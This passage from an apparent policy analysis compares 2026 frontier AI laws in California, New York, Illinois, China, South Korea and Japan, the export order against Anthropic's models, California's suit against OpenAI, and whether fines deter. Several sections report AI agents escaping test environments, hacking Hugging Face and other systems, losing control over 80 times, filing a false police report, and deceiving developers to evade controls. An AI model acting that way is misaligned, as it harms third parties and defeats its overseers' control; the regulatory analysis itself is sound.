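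- **Illinois's SB 315** starts on the same day. Developers must report significant safety incidents, and the law sets up confidential channels for employees with concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028 a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year.

SB 53 clearly covers a developer's internal use of its own models, while the EU's powers over such use are disputed. The developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The developer must also normally send the state a summary every three months of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use.

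But the law counts an incident as a catastrophe only if that single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. That heading applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company's lawyers could easily conclude that in this case it didn't.

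A state can do little about a weak framework. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard of safety. The attorney general can sue a company that publishes nothing, breaks its own framework, hides an incident or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, but cannot reject a framework for being too lenient. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because a company can be sued for breaking its own framework, a strict promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

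The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the final version dropped the ban and closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that the two states now require identical frameworks. New York's office has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office might use this authority to specify what an adequate framework contains, but a developer could argue in court that the legislature deliberately dropped the ban.

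At present, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it follows its framework. The audits in Illinois help with this because an auditor could compare the framework with the company's records, although the company would be paying for the work. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on compliance, so a company could pass by following a framework that promised little.

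### Frontier models below the compute threshold

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply. California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶ operations, a number from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The order required developers of models above that threshold to tell the federal government about their training and safety tests, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. New York uses the same number, and Illinois modelled its act on the California and New York laws.

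Laws most often define a frontier model by its training compute, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. For several years it was also a fair guide to which models were the most capable.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave legislators a reason to doubt that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations still identifies frontier models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, added that many had used far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, and *backslashN's Shortform*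 (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that its figure does too.

"Most" is not all, however. A commenter on that post, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, could still be above the line. Whether they are makes a large difference to Anthropic's duties in California:

1. **If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold**, it is a large frontier developer. It must publish and follow a framework, and SB 53 protects its whistleblowers. But the framework only has to cover models above the threshold, and so do the safety report at release, the summaries about internal use and the incident reports. If a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations broke into a hospital, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report it.
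2. **If it has never trained or started to train such a model**, none of SB 53's duties apply to it.

The public has lost little so far, since Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway. But those reports are voluntary for the smaller models, and SB 53 was meant to end the reliance on voluntary disclosure. This is less of a problem in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate smaller models. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law but would not count as a frontier model in California, where Anthropic is based.

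The gap will widen if training keeps getting more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A fixed threshold would then miss new models with the same abilities that worried legislators enough to pass the law.

Epoch AI, a research institute, had warned that as companies buy more computing power, a fixed threshold covers more and more models, until regulators have to either handle the larger number or raise the threshold. The law could cover dozens of large but unremarkable models and still miss a dangerous one trained with computing power below the threshold.

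A state would also find it hard to check which models are above the threshold, because only the developer knows how much computation it used. Anthropic says outsiders have usually guessed too high.

Legislators could add tests of what a model can do, one of the options in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. But a developer can't run those tests until it has trained the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers set common limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss much of a model's hacking ability.

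A simpler change would apply the duties to all of a company's most capable models once it qualifies as a large frontier developer, however efficiently it trained each one. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

### One complaint under SB 53

The first public dispute about SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. The dispute was therefore about what OpenAI had meant in its own framework.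 A judge might have to defer to the company's reading or find that its wording was careless, and neither ruling would do much to establish whether the model was safe.

California has not announced any penalty under SB 53, and it used other laws when it took a developer to court. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November in state court in San Francisco.

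The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance lets the state stop an activity that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a large number of people, such as polluting a river. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 does not require a developer to take reasonable care when testing a model, which the state says OpenAI failed to do.

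The state makes three main allegations:

1. **Dangerous testing.** OpenAI removed protections from models that it knew could hack, then tested them in an environment with known weaknesses and too little monitoring. It missed or ignored warning signs for weeks, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face.
2. **Misleading statements.** OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies.
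3. **Obstruction.** OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The complaint also reports that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than the public knew about. The number is hard to interpret without details, which the state says OpenAI refused to provide, because brief lapses in a sealed system would be very different from break-ins.

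The second allegation may be the easiest to prove, since the court can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. For the first, a judge would have to decide how carefully a company should test a model that can hack, and there is no settled standard. Nuisance law may not fit well either, because OpenAI could say that it harmed one company and a few other organisations, not the public at large. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone with a device on the internet.

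California wants an order to end the nuisance, an injunction against further unsafe conduct, and civil penalties. Civil penalties go to public funds, not to Hugging Face, although some news reports mention damages. The injunction probably matters most. A judge could, for example, order OpenAI to keep certain tests off any network connected to the internet and let an independent monitor inspect those tests.

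OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said the company takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated with the attorney general. Other companies' models have broken into outside systems, but that is a better reason to sue more companies than to drop this case.

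Four non-profit groups had already sued AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. It lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. As private plaintiffs, the groups must show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do.

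The state's case has barely started, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. OpenAI normally has 30 days to respond after formally receiving the complaint. California's best-known nuisance case, over lead paint, began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when three companies agreed to pay $305 million. The state could ask for a temporary injunction much sooner, but it would have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win.

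### How a lawsuit differs from a regulator's order

When the European Commission restricts a model under the AI Act, the developer has to comply and can then challenge the restriction in court. In California the attorney general must go to court first, and OpenAI can carry on until a judge orders otherwise. Regulators can also issue rules in advance, so developers know what to do. A lawsuit usually comes after the harm and binds only the companies in the case, so Anthropic and Google would not have to follow an injunction against OpenAI, though they may learn something from the ruling.

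General law has some advantages, however. It has no compute threshold or exemption for models still in testing, so it avoids the dispute that may hold up the Commission. It can also apply to the agent escapes of 2026 without California having predicted them in 2025.

A lawsuit can also uncover facts, because both sides have to hand over relevant documents and lawyers can question employees under oath. If OpenAI gave as little information as the state says it gave in response to the subpoenas, a judge could punish it. The lawsuit could produce a fuller account of the attack than Wijk and colleagues could give while working at OpenAI's invitation, though a court might keep much of it confidential.

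Many cases like this end in a settlement. OpenAI could agree to specific safety measures, which a court could enforce for years. The company already made binding commitments to California when Bonta allowed it to restructure in 2025, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The state has no such binding commitments from other developers.

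Other states have used general law. Florida sued OpenAI over the release of ChatGPT in June, before the Hugging Face attack. According to the Florida Attorney General, the suit relied on the state's law against deceptive trade practices and on common law. After the attack, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July. OpenAI had not released it, and this fact is central to the case. State lawyers are good at consumer protection, but few of them can consult anyone like AISI's staff.

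### Attempts to override the states

Pre-emption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter. Technology companies and the Trump administration have wanted Congress to use it against state AI laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American developers. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

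Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. His executive order could not repeal state laws, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

Congress has not passed a law that overrides the three states' laws. It is considering a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support, according to Barmann. If Congress passes a law, its wording will determine which state laws and lawsuits survive. The 2025 ban made exceptions for laws that apply to everyone, so a similar ban might end SB 53 but still let California sue OpenAI for nuisance.

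Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws conflict. Levi and colleagues call them an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have created "essentially a national framework". For frontier developers, the second description seems more accurate. The reporting deadlines differ, but a company could meet all of them by following the shortest. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so no large developer is likely to withdraw from them. New York's office can also accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of its own, if the federal government writes any.

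### A voluntary testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run by the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of AISI. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements, voluntary like AISI's, to let it test their models before and after release.

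CAISI has one source of influence that AISI lacks, because it is in the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. In June 2026 the bureau turned off access to two of the world's most capable models within a day.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the bureau ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the US, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. As worded, the order therefore applied to some of Anthropic's own staff.

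Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone the same day, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm describes the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. No court ruled on the order's legal basis, which was open to question because the bureau had generally treated online access to software differently from sending someone a copy.

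The restrictions ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for testing model security. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing the bureau's new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The restrictions had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

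### Whether national-security powers are the strongest tool

No government outside China has done anything as forceful to a frontier developer as the June order. The nearest comparison is from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. That block applied only in Italy, while the June order led to a worldwide shutdown of a leading model. The shutdown took hours, whereas the EU's enforcement had produced only letters after four months. Anthropic had good reason to obey, because wilfully breaking American export law is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The order didn't need a compute threshold because it named the two models it covered.

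But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. They limit who can have access to a model. They would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they give officials no routine way to learn that agents have escaped. Other companies could also learn little from the order. If the government does not publish the standard a model failed, the next developer can't know whether its own model meets it.

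National-security powers also leave a lot to officials' judgement, so an official who can shut down a dangerous model may also be able to shut down one whose developer has displeased the government. Federal export law exempts the bureau from most of the usual rules on public consultation and court review. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked that decision in March.

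Even so, the June order probably affected more than two models. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI. This was only a request, but a company that had seen what the Commerce Department could do in a day would have thought hard before refusing.

### Trump's position and the new Congress

Trump has been hard to predict on binding rules. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a task force led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, but later that month he was still telling foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. His administration has been more willing to use its existing powers than to ask Congress for a law that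 would also bind its successors.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to the newsletter Transformer, this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, so the first thing the new Congress gets from OpenAI may be its records of the 80 incidents.

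## Binding rules in China, South Korea and Japan

China has required approval for public chatbots since August 2023, well before any Western law on frontier AI. South Korea has regulated very large models since January 2026, and Japan passed an AI law with no penalties in 2025. None of these governments legislated mainly to prevent a catastrophe. China enforces its rules most strictly, but those rules mostly control the content of chatbots' answers.

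| Question | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a legal duty? | Yes, approval before public launch | Yes | Only to cooperate |
| Does it reach the developer before release? | Only for public services in China | It reaches foreign firms, but unreleased models are doubtful | Not in any specific way |
| Can an authority get the facts? | Yes, from companies seeking approval | Yes on paper, but mostly suspended until at least January 2027 | By asking |
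| Can its staff judge them? | Yes for content, unknown for dangerous capabilities | A small safety institute | A small safety institute |
| Does the sanction outweigh the gain? | Often, since a company can lose its service | No | Only if bad publicity is costly |
| Has the authority used its power? | Routinely | No known fine | Informal requests |

### How China approves a chatbot

China's Interim Measures on generative AI apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Providers must complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The filing works like a licence, because a provider can't lawfully open the service to the public until officials accept it.

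The company first tests its own model against a technical standard from 2024. Wang, Zhao and Cao (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, write that the authorities use such standards to interpret and enforce the rules. The standard lists 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, to discrimination, breaches of privacy and stolen trade secrets. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The company sends the results to the CAC's local office, which can test the service itself before passing the file to Beijing.

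An app that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a simpler local registration. But a company that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy must file, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market. A live service must display the model's name and its filing or registration number (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*).

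The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. It accepted another 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and AppInChina gives a total of 988 by the end of June 2026. So the process keeps out few companies, or at least few that persist. But the CAC publishes only the names of services it has accepted, so outsiders can't tell how many it turned away, how long the others waited, or what they had to change.

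Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a mark that people can notice and hidden data in the file. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that regulators soon began acting on missing labels of both kinds, and that Shanghai's regulator ran a special enforcement campaign on generative AI.

According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC can take down services that have not filed, and it concentrates on those with many users or illegal content. App stores have to check a service's filing before they list it, which saves officials a lot of work. Prosecutors have brought a criminal case against the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic text that its AI produced. In June 2025 the CAC said that the first stage of a national campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, but it did not publish a list that would let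 others check the count.

### Controlling content and controlling dangerous capability

China tests models mainly on their answers, but the agents of 2026 did harm through their actions. A model that refuses every question about the Tiananmen Square protests can still be very good at breaking into servers. A company could pass the whole assessment without learning whether its model would escape from a test environment.

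The rules also apply too late to catch such a model. The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, covered all generative AI services. Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and several government research institutes objected, and the final text three months later covered only services offered to the public in China, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model and run thousands of agents on it internally without filing anything. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and a user abroad can download them and use further training to remove the refusals that the CAC asked for.

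China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its official AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but the framework is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. This clause gives developers no specific duty, though DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* suggests that it could lead to further rules.

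The more detailed rules of 2026 cover other subjects. Chambers reports that AI companion services must now pass a security assessment once they reach a certain size, such as a million registered users, and in April the CAC published draft rules on digital avatars. No published Chinese rule appears to require developers to test for loss of control or to stop training a model that has become too dangerous.

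China could change this faster than most countries. The CAC already decides which AI services may open to the public, so it could add tests for hacking and biological weapons to the existing standard without a new regulator or law. The tests would still miss models that a company used only internally. Officials may also be discussing dangerous capabilities privately with the leading laboratories, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

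### South Korea's duties for very large models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. By then, the EU's safety obligations for frontier AI had applied since August 2025 and California's for three weeks. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials still described the Act as the first law anywhere to set such obligations.

Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, and the duties it places on companies mostly concern labelling and "high-impact" uses of AI. These uses include hiring, lending, health care, energy and the production of drinking water, according to CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). A firm that supplied a Korean water company with an agent to run its pumps would probably need a risk management plan, a person supervising the agent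 and records kept for five years, none of which British law specifically requires.

The duties closest to frontier safety are in Article 32. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that they apply to a system only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. its training used at least 10²⁶ operations in total;
2. it uses cutting-edge AI technology;
3. it is likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights.

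The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. A draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* would require a first report within three months and a report on any serious incident within seven days.

It is unclear whether any model qualifies. In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in the world had reached the threshold, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Epoch AI's estimates at the time put xAI's largest models above it, but only xAI could have confirmed this. The threshold is the same as California's, so it too would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which the company disclosed had used less computation. ITIF's *One Law Sets South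 Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a think tank that usually favours light regulation, had already called computation a poor predictor of risk. It recommended that South Korea's AI safety institute instead test deployed models and publish its findings. Such tests would better show how models behave in use, but like China's approval they would come too late for a model that escapes during training.

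The third condition could also exclude dangerous systems. An agent that breaks into a software company's servers may be dangerous without having any obvious effect on fundamental rights. The Act also defines a developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI, so it may not cover a research model that nobody outside the company uses.

The Act deals with foreign companies better than Britain's cyber bill does. According to the U.S. Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if its total annual revenue passes 1 trillion won (about $662 million), its AI revenue passes 10 billion won, or it has more than a million Korean users a day. OpenAI and Google have to comply. The representative submits the safety results for large models, so the ministry has someone within reach of South Korean courts.

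### A grace period on inspections as well as fines

For at least the first year, until 22 January 2027, the ministry is not imposing fines and has suspended most of the investigations that could lead to them. Shin & Kim write that it will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances, such as a death or a violation of human rights. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably not prompt an investigation.

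*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry had refused to suspend the duties themselves. Companies are therefore still legally bound by them. But IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes documents in which the ministry hoped for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". A grace period on fines is common when a law is new. Suspending inspections is harder to defend, because the ministry could have used them during the year to learn how developers manage risk, without punishing anybody.

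Even afterwards, the ministry can't fine a developer simply for failing to assess a model. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists only three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order. The ministry would first have to find the breach and order the developer to correct it. If the developer disobeyed, the ministry could fine it at most 30 million won, or about $20,000.

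So far the ministry has mostly answered questions, and it has announced no fines. Its help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, including 212 about labelling and other transparency duties and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact (Cho, 2026, in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Developers send their safety results to the minister, not the public, so outsiders cannot check whether any company has submitted them.

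Korean legislators have noticed some of the gaps and introduced nine amendment bills in six weeks last summer (Ahn, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). A bill from 25 June, almost a month before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, would make companies set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another, from 3 August, would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, even if they fall below the compute threshold, much as the European Commission can designate smaller models. In November the presidential council on AI decided that the government should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones (Kim, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and security, which the Act excludes, would get separate legislation.

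### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Most of the Act organises the government's own work, through a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing, so this duty is not much stronger than a voluntary commitment.

The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance and tell the public what it found. Ministers have said that in serious cases they could name the companies responsible. But the Act gives officials no right to enter a laboratory or demand a developer's records, so they could publicise only what they learned without those powers.

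Ministers chose this design partly because they thought Japan was using too little AI. A government white paper in 2024 found that about 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the US and 56% in China. The government wanted Japan to be the easiest country to develop and use AI in, and it thought criminal, privacy and copyright law already covered most harms. Japanese ministries are also used to getting results through informal guidance, which companies often follow because they will need the officials' goodwill later.

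This can work on a company with a reputation to protect in Japan. It is less likely to change how a laboratory in San Francisco tests an unreleased model, especially if Japanese officials have never heard of the test. In January 2026 the government asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from making sexualised images of real people, and X restricted the feature. But British and EU regulators, who could impose large fines, were pressing X at the same time, so Japan's request may have made little difference. Japanese officials also give much of their guidance in private, and there is no public record of the companies that ignored it.

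### Whether regulation elsewhere gives China an advantage

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers pace their work, with outside checks each time models reached a new level of ability. Trump objected that regulation would put the US behind in its race with China (Yoon, 2026, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*). Lord Markham had made much the same argument to the House of Lords.

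China regulates its AI developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba need approval before they can offer a chatbot to the public in China, while OpenAI needs no approval to launch one in California. Chinese developers have worked under these rules for more than three years and are still only some months behind the leading American developers. They might have been closer without the rules, but American limits on the export of advanced chips have probably slowed them more. China's government evidently also worried that the rules would hold developers back, since it weakened its 2023 draft when companies complained.

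A more careful version of the argument is that the two countries would be regulating different work. China's approval process burdens services offered to the public, whereas the rules that campaigners want in the West would burden training and internal testing, which Chinese laboratories can do without the CAC's approval. How much this difference matters depends on the rule. If American developers stopped training for a year and Chinese developers didn't, the Americans could easily lose their lead. But reporting an escaped agent takes a few engineers and lawyers a few days. OpenAI paused for eleven days in the autumn and still released one of the world's two strongest public models six weeks later. The race with China is therefore a good reason to oppose a long pause by one country, but a poor reason to oppose incident reports, inspections or protection for whistleblowers.

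A country's market rules also apply to Chinese companies that want to sell there. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, acting under a data protection law much older than the AI Basic Act, got DeepSeek to withdraw its app from Korean app stores for about two months. The regulator could do little about the model itself, because DeepSeek had published the weights and anyone in South Korea could still download them.

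## Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

South Korea can fine a developer about $20,000 for disobeying an order, while the EU can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars. The EU's maximum is large enough to deter developers if the Commission catches a fair share of breaches. The fines in the American state laws are too small to stop a company that could make a lot of money by releasing a model early, although it would also risk legal orders, lawsuits and lost customers.

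### Becker's model of deterrence

Economists usually start from a model that Gary Becker of the University of Chicago published in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a later printing of the essay, people commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. The expected value of an offence is

p × U(g − f) + (1 − p) × U(g)

Here g is the gain, f is the penalty in money, p is the chance of having to pay it, and U is how much the offender values a given sum. A company that cares only about its average profit values each dollar equally, so the formula simplifies to g − p × f. The breach loses money on average, and the penalty deters, when

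p × f > g

The probability p is the chance that a regulator notices the breach, proves it, decides to impose a penalty and wins any appeal.

The model assumes that companies choose to break the rule, though not that they have perfect information or calculate quickly. The simple version also assumes that they are indifferent to risk. Becker shows that offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the penalty, while those who dislike risk respond more to the penalty. The heads of AI companies may well like risk if they think that coming second in the race is worth very little.

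If a company considers only the expected fine, a government could halve the chance of catching it, double the fine and deter it just as well for less money. That would suit the EU's AI Office, which has few safety staff. But this approach works only if the law allows a high enough fine, and all the laws compared here cap fines.

### The maximum fines compared

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could gain $100 million by skipping required tests and releasing a model a month early. Its maximum EU fine would be $600 million. If it had a 10% chance of paying the full amount, the expected fine would be $60 million, so the breach would still be profitable. The fine would start to deter the developer only if that chance rose above 16.7% ($100 million divided by $600 million).

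The table applies the same calculation to the other laws. It assumes one breach and the full fine. For the British bill, it also assumes that the bill covers the developer.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum in the example | Chance of paying at which it starts to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 16.7% |
| UK cyber bill, serious breach | 4% of worldwide turnover or £17 million, whichever is higher | $800 million | 12.5% |
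| UK cyber bill, disobeying a national security direction | 10% of worldwide turnover or £17 million, whichever is higher, once regulations are in force | $2 billion | 5% |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Never |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million | Never |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million | Never |
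| South Korea | 30 million won | About $20,000 | Never |

The developer in the example takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Under the penalty clause of California's law (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026), the state would have to prove 100 separate violations to cancel out the developer's gain. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

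New York made a similar cut. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) gives the earlier text, which had fines of $10 million and then $30 million and let the attorney general seek an injunction. The current version, New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), has lower fines and doesn't mention an injunction. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the new stakes "modest" and reported that the governor had pressed for lower penalties. Even the original $30 million would not have deterred the developer in the example, but losing the injunction could matter more if the attorney general can't seek one under another law.

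Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed Illinois law sets the same penalty amounts as New York's. Under the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*), a developer that fails to register also pays $1,000 a day.

Small fines may be enough to enforce some of these duties. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident costs a large company very little, so a likely fine of $1 million is a reasonable incentive to comply. But the three states set the same maximum fine for a company that breaks its published framework, and following a framework could mean delaying a model, which costs far more.

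The British maximum penalties look the toughest, but the definition of turnover may reduce them. The UK government's *Enforcement* (2025) says ministers intend to define turnover in proportion to the regulated services a company provides in the UK. If the example's developer made 5% of its revenue in Britain and only that revenue counted, the maximum for a serious breach would fall from $800 million to $40 million, and it would no longer deter. *Enforcement* also says the existing maximum of £17 million can be less than a large company would spend on complying. Narayan told MPs in February that the bill would allow "more meaningful penalties" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2026)), but a narrow definition of turnover could cancel much of the increase.

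The bill would also allow daily fines of up to £100,000 for continuing breaches, according to Macfarlanes' *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill progresses through Parliament*. Over the month in the example, these would add up to about £3 million. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still before Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

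### What fines have done to large technology companies

Authorities rarely impose the maximum. Three of the best-known European fines on technology companies were well below it:

| Case | Fine | Share of the previous year's revenue | Legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Android phones (2018) | €4.34 billion | About 4.6% | 10% |
| Meta, data transfers (2023) | €1.2 billion | About 1.1% | 4% |
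| Apple, App Store rules (2025) | €500 million | About 0.15% | 10% |

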